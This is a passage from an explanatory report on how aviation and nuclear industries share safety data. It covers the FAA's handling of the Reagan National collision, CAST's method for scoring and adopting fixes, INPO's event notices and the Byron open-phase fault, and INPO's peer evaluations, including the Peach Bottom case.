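The Army knew even less, because it had no programme for monitoring flight data from its helicopters, and its pilots' system for reporting near misses contained no events near the airport. Price reports that 49 percent of helicopters flying the route exceeded its altitude limits at least once, and that helicopter operators did not know when they had set off a warning on an airliner. The 2013 audit had already found that ASIAS held little data from helicopters and private aircraft, even though they shared crowded airspace with airliners in places such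 as New York.

Even so, staff at the airport's control tower had recognised the danger without pooled data. They formed a working group on helicopters after an airplane came within 200 feet of one and had to abandon its landing. The group recommended moving or removing the route, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, but the FAA did neither.

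The NTSB mainly blamed this kind of failure. *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the agency's summary of the case, gives the probable cause as the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review routes and available data, its failure to act on recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots seeing each other. It names several further causes, including the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet. It lists poor data sharing and analysis among the FAA, aircraft operators and others only as a contributing factor.

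As with TWA 514, the FAA had received a warning, and better sharing might have made it harder to dismiss. A monthly count of encounters on the route would have given the working group firmer evidence than one bad landing. The data was probably good enough to produce that count, since in April 2025, after the accident, the FAA published a review of charted helicopter routes across the country based on flight paths, cockpit alerts and near-collision reports. CBS News reports that the FAA's wider effort has led to safety changes at some airports, including the main one in Las Vegas.

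### Audits, a bill and a registry of hazards

The 2021 audit had found that the FAA lacked a robust process for deciding which ASIAS analyses to do first. No one can know whether a better process would have put Reagan National near the top of the list. The inspector general has since found related problems in the FAA's work on runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. The FAA mostly studied incursions one airport at a time, and its divisions did not fully share their data, according to AIN's *FAA Progressing on Runway Safety Recommendations* (2025). The FAA accepted all five of the auditors' recommendations.

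The NTSB asked the FAA to write an objective definition of a close encounter and to publish a database of encounters and their locations. It also wanted the FAA to tell everyone involved in a near collision soon afterwards, while the data still exists, so that an Army unit, for example, would learn that its helicopter had set off an airliner's warning. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill drafted in February of that year, has sections on close encounters, on notifying people about them and on analysing the data.

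In January 2026 the FAA also announced a single office to run safety management for the whole agency, work that five of its divisions had done separately. The FAA (2026) expects this to let it share safety data more freely. The new office addresses the split between divisions, but the air traffic division already held the encounter data for Reagan National and did not use it well enough.

USAST has its own list of possible hazards, the Aerospace National Safety Issue Registry (ANSIR), which does not replace the flight data stored at MITRE. In August 2025, the FAA proposed shielding the registry's contents from public disclosure. When ASIAS finds a potential problem, a working group evaluates it and shares the results with a safety assurance team, which decides whether to enter the problem in the registry and study it further.

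A common list could help government and industry choose what to work on first. It might also have made the tower group's proposal harder to ignore, since airlines and manufacturers would have known about the hazard too. But someone has to recognise a hazard before it can go on the list, and under the protection the FAA proposed, the public could not check what happened to it afterwards.

The database the NTSB wants would be open to everyone. The argument that publicity discourages candour is much weaker here, because radar records an aircraft's position whether or not anyone reports an encounter.

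## How CAST turns accident analysis into agreed fixes

Pooled data can reveal a hazard, but someone still has to choose a remedy, pay for it and check that airlines adopt it. In US commercial aviation, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which government and industry set up in 1997, has had this job. CAST calls a specific fix a "safety enhancement" when it has adopted the fix and its members have committed to carry it out.

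CAST began after a run of crashes. Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people, according to Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST and described its first decade in AeroSafety World (2007). In February 1997, a White House commission chaired by Vice President Al Gore called for cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years.

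During the 1990s, the FAA, Congress and industry groups made over a thousand safety recommendations, but the accident rate stayed roughly level (GAO, *Aviation Safety*, 2000). GAO estimated that if the rate did not change, growth in flying would raise the number of fatal commercial accidents from six a year to nine by 2007. Government and industry needed a way to agree on which recommendations to carry out first.

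### Who sits at the table

The FAA, NASA and a coalition of manufacturers and airlines formed the core of CAST. They soon added the Department of Defense and the unions that represent pilots and controllers, since a fix that changes how people fly or direct aircraft needs their cooperation. Boeing and Airbus are both members. Engine makers share a seat, and in a 2008 presentation CAST listed General Electric as representing its rivals Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce. One co-chair comes from government and the other from industry.

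Each organisation sends senior people with the authority to commit it to specific actions. Joining is voluntary, but members expect one another to support the agreements they reach. They also keep opinions voiced in meetings confidential, and nobody may pass on sensitive data without its owner's consent.

CAST needed little sensitive data in its early years. Its first analysis team worked from ten accident reports by official investigators in several countries, so no airline had to reveal its own near misses to a competitor. The members had worked together for about a decade before CAST created ASIAS, which asked airlines for much more.

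### From a crash to a list of fixes

CAST begins with a class of accident. It assembled a baseline of US accidents from 1987 to 1996 in which people died or the aircraft was destroyed, and picked the three classes that killed the most people. These were loss of control in flight, accidents during approach and landing, and controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground.

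A joint safety analysis team then sets out the sequence of events in each accident it has chosen to study, marking every point at which someone made a mistake or failed to act. Some of these problems may not appear in the official report. For each problem, the team proposes one or more possible fixes, called interventions.

TWA 514 is too old to be in CAST's data, but it can illustrate the method. One problem was that the crew did not know what "cleared for the approach" required of them. An intervention on CAST's later lists would address this by having airlines require crews to query controllers whenever they are uncertain about a clearance. Another problem was that the crew had no warning of the mountain ahead, which could be fixed with equipment that warns crews about terrain. Either fix might have prevented the crash, so the team would list both and leave the choice for later.

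The first team proposed 106 interventions against controlled flight into terrain, and later teams proposed 192 for approach and landing and 292 for loss of control. By 2008 CAST had considered more than 900 interventions and reduced them to 70 safety enhancements.

### The scoring formula

A second group, the joint safety implementation team, decides which proposals are worth pursuing. CAST's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) sets out the arithmetic:

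**priority = overall effectiveness × feasibility**

The analysis team rates each fix from 0 to 6 on how well it would have prevented the accidents the team studied. The implementation team gives the fix a second rating, from 1 to 3, by averaging its scores on six tests: whether it is technically possible, whether anyone can finance it, whether it would work in daily operations, whether it can be ready on time, whether it can avoid a lengthy regulatory process, and whether the public would accept it.

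These are some of the real scores from 2001. CAST rounded the inputs, so the products do not match them exactly.

| Proposed fix | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design checklists so that critical items come first | 5 | 2.8 | 14.2 |
| Develop cockpit displays that draw the terrain ahead | 5 | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| Install terrain awareness and warning systems | 5 | 2.2 | 10.8 |
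| Set rules for recognising and abandoning an unstable approach | 4 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Make head-up displays standard equipment | 1.8 | 3 | 5.4 |

To see how feasibility could come to 2.2, suppose the team gave terrain warning systems these invented scores: 3 for technology, 1 for finance, 2 each for operations, schedule and regulation, and 3 for public acceptance. The six scores total 13 and average 2.17. Multiplying that average by 5 gives 10.8.

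The team sorted its 192 proposals into 20 projects. It counted a project as high priority if at least one of its proposals scored 5.1 or higher, and 13 projects qualified. Earlier work covered several of these. The team merged another into its other projects and recommended one for research, which left five to carry out: aircraft design, crew training, cockpit equipment, maintenance and safety culture.

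The formula gives feasibility a lot of weight. A fix rated 5 for effectiveness but 1 on every feasibility test would score 5.0 and miss the cutoff, while the head-up display passed with an effectiveness of only 1.8. The scores are also less independent than they look, because working groups of three or four people scored feasibility first, and then the whole team changed the scores until everyone agreed.

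The method also handles some kinds of fix badly. The analysis team did not rate the effectiveness of 21 proposals, including FOQA programmes and a no-blame reporting system with protection from lawsuits. Such programmes are valuable because they find hazards that nobody yet knows about, so it is hard to say which past crashes they would have prevented. CAST adopted a FOQA project anyway, through the team working on controlled flight into terrain.

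### Money, commitments and tracking

As projects accumulated, they began to compete for the same people and money, so CAST set up a permanent data team to compare them. The team weighted every accident in the data by severity and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of each accident.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three past accidents have weights of 1, 1 and 0.5. A project would have had a 60 percent chance of preventing the first, no chance of preventing the second and a 40 percent chance of preventing the third. The project removes 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8 out of a total of 2.5, or 32 percent of the risk. CAST can then compare that reduction with the project's cost.

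Matthews reports that the whole plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years. The data team put the average cost of accident risk at $90 per flight and expected the plan to lower it to $32, saving more than $670 million a year. These are CAST's own estimates, and their accuracy depends on how well experts judged what each fix would prevent. But the estimated savings are large enough that the plan would be worth its cost even if the estimates were quite optimistic, which helps explain why companies agreed to pay.

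Before final approval, each project needs a detailed plan that names the organisation responsible for each step and the date it is due. Under the 2001 plan for crew training, the airlines' trade association would write a training guide by June of that year. The FAA would issue a bulletin in August "strongly recommending" the topics, then check in October and again the following August which airlines were not teaching them. The plan did not require airlines to change their training, but any airline that ignored the guide could expect the FAA to find out.

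Some plans asked for little that was new. The maintenance project's stated purpose was to re-emphasise existing rules, and three of its four actions had completion dates in 1997 or 1998, before the analysis team had submitted its report. The number of enhancements CAST has completed is therefore a poor guide to how much change it has brought about.

GAO's reviewers considered the selection process reasonable, but in 2000 they found CAST's tracking system too vague to show whether members were carrying out the fixes. They also noted that the FAA had a history of not following through on safety recommendations. The FAA agreed that tracking needed to improve but wanted less detail than GAO did.

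### Terrain warnings, from analysis to cockpit

The ground proximity warning systems that the FAA required after TWA 514 measured the distance to the ground below, so they could warn too late when a steep mountain lay ahead. The newer terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) takes the aircraft's position from GPS and compares its flight path with a stored map of terrain, obstacles and runways. According to Air & Space's *Ground Proximity Warnings*, this can give a crew 30 to 120 seconds of warning. TAWS also keeps working when the aircraft is set up for landing, which the FAA (2000) cited as an advantage.

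CAST made TAWS its first safety enhancement. CAST's implementation plan, *SE001 DIP*, aimed for TAWS on every aircraft in the US airline fleet, with annual reports on the percentage that complied. It also aimed for a final FAA rule, and CAST's project lead worked with the FAA's rulemaking team until that rule was ready, so the voluntary and compulsory efforts proceeded at the same time.

Airlines began installing the equipment before the FAA issued the rule in March 2000 and before CAST's team published its final report that June. This was partly voluntary, but airlines also knew that a rule was coming, and starting early would spread the cost. CAST had not discovered the remedy itself. GAO found that the teams moved fastest where earlier studies had already produced widely supported recommendations.

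The rule set a final deadline of March 29, 2005. According to a later report to CAST, held by the aviation safety library SKYbrary, no US-registered airplane equipped with TAWS had suffered a controlled flight into terrain. That is what one would expect if the equipment worked, but the period was short and such accidents are rare, so the record cannot show exactly how many crashes TAWS prevented.

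The 2001 list included a proposal to reduce false warnings from the older systems, and the first ASIAS study showed that TAWS had the same problem. Reports of nuisance alerts fell after CAST adopted fixes, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). CAST could not have found and corrected this side effect of its own fix from crash reports alone.

TAWS is the clearest case of a CAST fix that became US law. Much of the approach and landing programme relied instead on guidance, training and changes to company manuals. Matthews writes that China, however, incorporated many of CAST's recommendations into its revised aviation regulations.

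### What consensus costs

Because CAST requires everyone's agreement, each member has a veto, although it may never have to use it openly. Employees of the companies that would pay for a fix help score its feasibility. If they doubt that anyone can finance the fix, its score falls before the fix reaches CAST for approval.

Proposals for the 2001 safety culture project included updating the limits on crews' working hours, which can set airlines against pilots' unions, and ending the government's tracking of on-time arrivals. The actions CAST approved were much milder. Chief executives and safety directors would promote safety more visibly, airlines would make sure that safety information reached their manuals and training, and the FAA would finish a database of flight manuals. CAST did not record a veto, and it said other bodies were already working on most of the proposals it left out. Even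 so, milder actions are the sort of result one would expect when management and labour both have to agree.

Consensus also takes time. The team studying turbulence began work in late 1999, but its projects did not start until 2003. Loss of control caused more fatal accidents in US commercial aviation than any other problem, yet CAST started with controlled flight into terrain, where others had already done much of the analysis. GAO worried that early projects might use up money that better, later projects would need. It asked for a procedure for moving funds between projects, and the FAA disagreed.

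A later effort took even longer. In 2010 a team of 20 experts began studying accidents in which crews lost track of the aircraft's attitude or speed. Airbus, Boeing and Embraer, which compete to sell airliners, supplied people for the implementation team, according to CAST's *Airplane State Awareness Joint Safety Implementation Team Final Report* (2014). Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reported that some of the chosen technologies might not be certified or in wide use until 2035. The need for consensus explains only part of the delay, because new cockpit equipment takes years to design and certify under any system.

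CAST also depends on its members for people and money. Its teams have drawn on 45 to 50 specialists each, and CAST could not stop an airline in financial trouble from withdrawing its experts. NASA does some of the research, and Feary, Mumaw and Billman worked there on better ways for designers to test whether a cockpit keeps its crew aware of what the aircraft is doing.

The FAA has since put some pressure on airlines to consider the voluntary fixes. Since 2018 every scheduled US airline has had to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. Inspectors check whether an airline has used it to consider the risks that CAST and ASIAS identified, and may increase surveillance of the airline if it has not. An airline can still decide that a particular enhancement does not suit its operation, but it must show that it has considered the hazard.

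### From accidents to early signs

CAST's success made its original method less useful. By 2007 its data team estimated that the fixes had removed 73 percent of the fatality risk. The FAA later reported an 83 percent fall between 1998 and 2008, which it credited to new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST's work. As crashes became rarer, CAST had fewer to study. GAO had also pointed out that fatal accidents were too infrequent to show whether any one fix was working, and that past crashes might not resemble future ones.

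The team on runway incursions was the first to study incidents instead of accidents, because few incursions kill anyone. It proposed 22 interventions, which became seven projects. CAST then had its data team work out how to find risks in incident data before they caused an accident, and created ASIAS to supply more of that data. By 2018, CAST's members had adopted more than 100 enhancements, and the most recent 22 all drew on ASIAS data. That is a much larger share than the 2013 audit found, although the FAA's count may include fixes that used ASIAS's public data.

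Incidents are common enough that experts can tell fairly quickly whether a fix has worked, as they could from the fall in nuisance alerts. But incidents are harder to score than crashes, where experts can ask whether a fix would have saved that aircraft. To score a fix against several thousand unstable approaches, they first have to estimate how many would have ended in a crash, and CAST's old formula doesn't include a way to make that estimate.

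CAST's next goal was to halve the remaining fatality risk between 2010 and 2025. AVweb reported that CAST would also bring helicopter operators and the military into its programmes. The collision near Reagan National showed how incomplete this work was.

It is unclear whether CAST met the goal. The goal was defined by estimated risk, so a single accident can't show whether it was met. Counting deaths would be simpler, but fatal crashes are so rare that the result depends heavily on whether the period includes January 2025, the month of that collision.

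### The U.S. Aviation Safety Team

CAST no longer works as a separate body. The older safety teams have moved into the U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST), according to USAST's *CAST Reports*. USAST's *Welcome to the U.S. Aviation Safety Team* says the new team brings ASIAS and CAST, now called the U.S. Commercial Aviation Safety Team, under one governing structure with other aviation safety groups.

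Analysts still monitor data for hazards, experts develop a fix, members carry it out and analysts check the results. USAST now assembles temporary teams of front-line experts as problems arise, but the enhancements they develop are still voluntary. USAST says it wants the people who can deal with a hazard to learn of it sooner after its discovery.

There is a good case for joining the groups, because neither a team for airlines nor one for private aircraft is clearly responsible for a route that airliners share with military helicopters. A single body can assign the route to someone, but a voluntary team still cannot order the FAA to move it.

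The merger may also make the work harder for outsiders to follow. In 2001 the approach and landing team asked CAST to treat its report as a public document because many of the companies that needed the fixes had not taken part, so anyone can still check the report's scores. The order protecting USAST's records covers risk assessments, so the public may not be able to check the next set in the same way.

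## How nuclear operators circulate lessons from events

The operators at Three Mile Island had never heard about the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, and INPO's first task was to make sure that such warnings reached operators. CAST can look for fixes that suit thousands of similar flights, but nuclear plants are fewer and differ more, so INPO mostly circulates accounts of individual events and leaves each plant to work out whether the same thing could happen there. Its original system was the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN).

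### Too many reports for one utility

After the accident, the NRC required every plant owner to study events at other plants as well as its own, and to build the lessons into its training. In a 1982 letter to owners, it acknowledged that this meant sorting through several thousand event reports a year from American plants alone, which would be expensive for any one utility. The letter is in a file of NRC papers with Denton's *Meeting With INPO* (1982), a memo by the agency's head of reactor regulation.

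Under SEE-IN, INPO would collect and screen the raw event reports for all plant owners. The NRC endorsed the arrangement and told owners they would not need large staffs to do this themselves. Owners still had to get INPO's findings to the right people and turn its recommendations into changes at the plant.

The NRC and INPO had disagreed about whether the NRC should audit INPO's screening. NRC staff expected to do so periodically, as they did with companies that sold safety services to plants. INPO objected that it was neither a contractor nor a licence holder, and thought the NRC could judge the work by its results. Under their agreement, each gave the other a list of the events it considered significant. The NRC could therefore notice if INPO left out something important, although it could not tell why from the lists alone.

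INPO also brought in the companies that design reactors. Its 1981 staff chart, in Denton's file, includes liaison engineers for four rival manufacturers, Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox. Babcock & Wilcox, which had kept its engineers' warnings about Davis-Besse inside the company, now had a contact in the INPO department that wrote warnings for the industry.

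### From an event to a notice

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) gives the fullest public account of how the system works. At the time, American plants reported more than 2,000 events a year to INPO, or 30 to 40 per station, typically within 50 days. Many were minor. One station found scoring on a cylinder in an emergency diesel generator, which powers safety equipment when the plant loses outside electricity. The damage could have disabled the generator, so other stations inspected theirs before any broke down.

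INPO's staff screen and code each entry, then analyse how significant the event is. If it holds a lesson for other plants, they send out a notice. A plant with an urgent problem can post a message on Nuclear Network, INPO's electronic exchange, without waiting for this review. The message reaches all users at once, which saves the plant from answering the same question dozens of times.

An event at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina shows how lessons usually reach other operators. In June 1989, water that had not drained properly caused an electrical fault near a transformer. Maintenance workers trying to clear the fault put a jumper cable in the wrong place. The plant lost two of the pumps that circulate water through the reactor, and the operators shut the reactor down. On September 27, INPO sent the industry a Significant Event Report in which it attributed the event to a lack of preventive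 maintenance. INPO also planned a broader report on power losses at three plants with similar maintenance problems.

INPO's notices have different grades, and the grade determines how much a member has to do. These were the main ones in 2007:

| Notice | Purpose | What a member had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant Operating Experience Report (SOER) | The most important lessons, with recommendations | Evaluate the recommendations and take appropriate action, which INPO's inspectors then checked |
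| Significant Event Report (SER) | Events of the next level of importance | Review it and act as appropriate |
| Significant Event Notification (SEN) | Events ranked below those in an SER | Review it and act as appropriate |
| Topical Report | Trends over several years, such as failures of large motors | Use it to assess the plant's own performance |

INPO also keeps a searchable archive of every report since the programme began, and writes short briefings that supervisors can read to workers just before a particular job.

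In 2002 INPO issued an SOER about Davis-Besse, where serious corrosion had damaged the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO attributed the damage to the plant's safety culture as well as to the metal. It asked every plant to discuss the case with all its nuclear managers and supervisors, periodically assess how seriously its organisation took safety, and investigate any abnormal reading without a ready explanation. According to INPO, every American plant carried out the recommendations, and INPO inspection teams reviewed what each had done.

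These follow-up checks can find problems that the plant has missed. One team, checking a plant's response to an SOER, found a transformer that would probably have failed catastrophically without prompt repair. INPO did not name the plant, so outsiders cannot verify the story, but it illustrates why sending a notice is not enough. United sent its pilots a notice before the TWA 514 crash, but the NTSB's account describes no such follow-up, even within the airline.

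The lighter duties for lower grades are sensible, because requiring plants to answer all 2,000 entries formally would recreate the burden SEE-IN was meant to remove. But these lighter duties make the initial grading very important. If INPO's analysts underrate an event, plants may look at the notice, decide that it does not apply to them and hear no more about it. INPO's inspectors assess how well each plant learns from events elsewhere, but that is a looser check than going through a list of recommendations.

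### Predicting when a shared part will fail

Event reports are less useful for estimating how often ordinary parts break, so operators report failures to a separate database. When SEE-IN began, that database was the Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System. By 2007 INPO was running the Equipment Performance and Information Exchange (EPIX), which covered equipment important to safety and reliability.

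A mandatory report that the Byron plant in Illinois sent to the NRC in 2012 gives an idea of the details involved. The form records the type of cause, the electrical system affected, the part that failed (an insulator) and its manufacturer (Ohio Brass). It also notes that the plant had to report the failure to EPIX.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has four valves of a certain type and tests each one monthly, which makes 480 tests over ten years. If the valve fails once in every 500 tests on average, there is about a 38 percent chance of no failures in that time, and the plant's staff might conclude that the valve never fails. A hundred such plants would run 48,000 tests and have about 96 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate and perhaps to notice that one manufacturer's version fails more often than the others.

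The plant can then inspect or replace its valves before one fails. It can also put the industry's failure rate into its risk assessment, a calculation of how likely its emergency systems are to work when needed. The laboratory study of emergency generators that Lochbaum cited used data from EPIX. It compared manufacturers and found that generators usually failed to start because of their instruments and control circuits.

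An industry average can still be wrong for a plant whose equipment is older than most, runs in damper conditions or is less well maintained, so its engineers have to combine the industry's figures with what they know about their own valves.

### Mandatory reports and the public

INPO's exchange works alongside a compulsory one. According to *Reportability*, an NRC training text, federal rules require plants to report certain events to the NRC, both to help with emergencies and so that other plants can learn from them. These reports are public. If INPO discovers a defect that the law requires a plant to report, it tells the plant's managers, and if they have not reported the defect, INPO must make sure that a report is filed.

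An operator gains little by hiding a serious event from INPO, because it would usually have to tell the NRC anyway. INPO also circulates accounts of smaller problems that the law does not require operators to report, along with its own analysis of what other plants should learn.

The NRC also sends out warnings. Its bulletins typically require owners to show that their plants are safe from a problem or to fix it, while its information notices only describe the problem and require no reply. Information notices are much like INPO's lower-grade notices, except that they are public.

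This overlap led to a dispute over what information the public was missing. In October 1988 the NRC agreed to make reasonable efforts to check INPO's reports before issuing an information notice about an event. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that, over the previous two years, the NRC had dropped about 12 notices because INPO had already alerted the industry. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year in that period, so the practice affected a small share of its warnings.

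Brunswick was one of the 12. In December 1989, NRC staff decided that the industry needed to know about the event and drafted a notice. They abandoned the draft after learning that INPO had sent out its report in September and was preparing the broader one. In another case, they were about to warn plants about badly adjusted relief valves when INPO's own report appeared in February 1990.

Plants lost little from these decisions, and in Brunswick's case INPO had reached the plants before the NRC started writing. The public lost more. GAO acknowledged that most of the facts were already available in the plants' mandatory reports, but the NRC had not published its judgment that the Brunswick event might matter at other plants. Without that, someone living near another plant would have had to find the Brunswick report among thousands and realise that it might matter locally.

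GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already covered the same issue. This seems right. The notices need not have made plants less candid, because the NRC could use facts that plants had already been required to disclose. The NRC would have had to write roughly six more notices a year. GAO also noted that the NRC sometimes dropped a notice when a reactor manufacturer had already warned its customers, but in those cases the NRC published the manufacturer's warning.

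### The broken wire at Byron

A later event shows that a problem can recur even after plants have reported it. Nuclear plants take outside electricity through sets of three conductors, called phases. On January 30, 2012, an insulator broke at the Byron plant and one conductor came loose. The reactor shut down automatically, but its safety equipment stayed connected to the faulty supply. The plant was designed to switch to its diesel generators only when two detectors both registered a loss of voltage, and with one conductor gone, only one of them did. The operators took about eight minutes to work out what was wrong and disconnect the supply by hand, and the diesels then started.

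The plant's owner reported the design weakness to the NRC on February 3, in a report it marked as voluntary. On March 1 the NRC (2012) sent every reactor owner an information notice, which also described two earlier cases. In 2005 a line supplying the neighbouring FitzPatrick and Nine Mile Point plants in New York had a broken phase for about three weeks before the local grid operator noticed odd readings. In 2007 workers at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania found a break that had gone unnoticed for 26 days.

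All three plants had filed public reports on these earlier events with the NRC. FitzPatrick changed its test to measure current as well as voltage, and Nine Mile Point added an alarm. But two years later Beaver Valley was still using a voltage test that could not detect this kind of break. In both cases the broken line was carrying little or no power, so the fault could be mistaken for a weakness in one plant's testing. Byron's line was supplying its safety equipment, which made the danger much easier to see.

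Lochbaum argues that this pattern is common, since very few of the NRC's warnings describe a new problem and most collect several earlier examples. He thinks the hard part is making sure a fix still works ten years later and is not undone by a newer one. That is a fair criticism of both the NRC and INPO. SEE-IN was built to stop plants from missing each other's warnings, but it cannot by itself make them recognise which ones matter.

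The response to Byron was quick at first. According to *Open-Phase Analysis for Nuclear Plants*, a page by ETAP, which sells electrical engineering software, INPO began alerting American plants to the weakness. The NRC records that the industry's chief nuclear officers also approved a joint effort to fix it. On July 27 the NRC followed its notice with a bulletin that gave each owner 90 days to answer questions about its electrical design (Xcel Energy, *Response to NRC Bulletin 2012-01*, 2012). The repairs took far longer, and the NRC (2023) did not close the bulletin until March 2023, eleven years after the event. Even then, it still had to inspect the work at two new reactors.

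### Sharing across borders

Nuclear operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster to do internationally some of what INPO did in the United States. It has more than 120 members, which run over 430 reactors, according to INPO's *Our History*. Its regional centres are in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

WANO's members exchange event reports through INPO's Nuclear Network, and WANO reissued INPO's 2002 report on Davis-Besse as its own document. After plants in Canada and Sweden had faults like the one at Byron, WANO began warning operators outside the United States about them. Lessons also reach American plants from abroad. In 2011 the NRC warned some American plant owners that control rods had cracked at a foreign plant. The cracks let out boron, which absorbs neutrons and slows the chain reaction, so the rods might wear out sooner than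 the owners expected.

Omissions from members' reports are harder for WANO to notice in the international system than for INPO in the American one. In the United States, INPO can compare what its members send with what the law requires them to tell the NRC. WANO's members answer to many national regulators, which have different rules about what plants must report and what the public may see.

Foreign reports can also come with limits on who may read them. In 1982, the NRC and INPO agreed to enter foreign information in a shared database only if it came without restrictions on further distribution. An American plant could therefore miss a warning from abroad that the NRC already had.

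## How INPO inspects its members and gets them to act

INPO grades its members, unlike ASIAS and CAST, which tell airlines about hazards and help them agree on fixes. In a peer evaluation, INPO staff and experienced people from other operators inspect a plant, tell its chief executive what they found and rate the plant from 1 to 5. INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor, so the effect of a bad rating depends on who else learns of it and what they can do.

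### A peer evaluation, step by step

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. Roughly every sixth year, a team from WANO, the international operators' association, does the evaluation instead. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, and *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its report, describes an inspection that lasts five or six weeks. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, spends two weeks on site, takes a week to write up its findings and may spend another reviewing them with INPO's president.

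An inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The visitors know current practice and take ideas home. But they also know that INPO will soon inspect their own plants, which may make them lenient. The commission notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too gently, and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

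The inspectors cover operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training. They watch control room crews handle emergencies in a simulator and, if the timing allows, a real startup, shutdown or refuelling. They also look at how well departments work together and whether managers act on problems. INPO writes the standards with the industry's help, and these are often stricter than the NRC's rules.

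INPO's papers on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, now in the NRC's files, include some of the inspectors' notes. One standard was that managers should monitor and improve the plant's work. In December 1985 an inspector found that managers were not involved enough in daily work, gave examples of poor maintenance and housekeeping, and recommended that managers regularly watch jobs being done. Before the closing meeting, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's chairman extracts and draft findings with recurring problems marked in the margin.

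At that meeting the team presents its findings to the chief executive. It often adds impressions that are too subjective for the written report but may signal future problems. The company then commits to specific corrections, which go into the final report, and the next team checks whether they worked. Plants with low ratings get extra visits in the meantime.

The chief executive also receives the rating privately. This practice developed from a 1983 meeting at which INPO gave chief executives an overall judgment of each plant. The judgments later became numbers. The shares in this table come from the oil spill commission, and the descriptions come from INPO's 2007 report.

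| Rating | Share of plants, about 2010 | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40 percent | Strong leadership, self-criticism and very reliable equipment |
| 2 | 40 to 50 percent | Similar to plants rated 1 |
| 3 or 4 | 10 to 15 percent | May have low standards, widespread equipment problems or staff who lack basic knowledge |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | Safety margin substantially reduced |

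Since most plants get a 1 or a 2, the rating draws attention to the few that don't.

### What happens to a plant with a bad rating

At INPO's annual conference, usually in November, its president meets the chief executives alone and tells them every plant's rating. Attendance is mandatory, according to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication. Any chief executive whose plant is rated 4 must explain the rating on the spot. At the dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the plants rated 1. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal units.

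This puts pressure on someone who can replace managers and spend money. It also makes it easier for other companies to help. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an Exelon engineering manager who spent a week in 2006 advising the River Bend plant, owned by a competitor, Entergy. An operator there who had met him at an industry committee had asked for his help.

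A bad rating can also cost an operator money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company through which operators insure their plants, reads the ratings at INPO's offices and charges the best plants lower premiums. An operator that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight. The oil spill commission reported that no operator had ever left, and that if one did, NEIL's board would in practice quickly discuss ending that operator's insurance.

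INPO inspects training separately. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board renews accreditation every four years for a plant's training programmes, which cover jobs from shift manager to maintenance technician. It can also put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. INPO supports the board but does not control its decisions, and utilities may hold no more than two of its five seats. The NRC relies on this work. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO.

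If a company still does not act, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which could make the plant hard to insure. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member.

INPO's leverage comes partly from the NRC, which can order a plant to shut down. INPO meets the agency four times a year and, according to the oil spill commission, notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. A chief executive who ignores INPO may therefore have to explain why to the NRC.

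### Two years of warnings at Peach Bottom

INPO had to use nearly all of these methods against the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the two reactors at Peach Bottom. In January 1988 Pate wrote to a committee of the company's board, recounting INPO's dealings with the plant. The letter is INPO's own account, but the attached reports support much of it.

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline. Supervisors were unwilling to correct poor work, and plant managers thought headquarters might overrule them if they enforced higher standards. INPO reported this to the chief executive and the chief operating officer.

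The next team came earlier than normal, in December 1985, and rated the plant 5. Pate found the company's managers so defensive at the closing meeting that he sent the chairman a special letter about it. TMIA, a campaign group, says that INPO identified 431 shortfalls and that Pate warned the chairman that performance would not improve until the chairman personally acknowledged the problem.

In March 1986 operators made errors with the control rods. Similar events had happened at other plants, but the company had not trained its operators on them. Pate raised this in person with the two top executives the following month.

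In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors. INPO's inspectors returned in October, found some improvement and raised the rating to 4. In November the NRC's chairman met privately with the company's chief executive.

Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to the company's managers, and when nothing changed, they went to the NRC.

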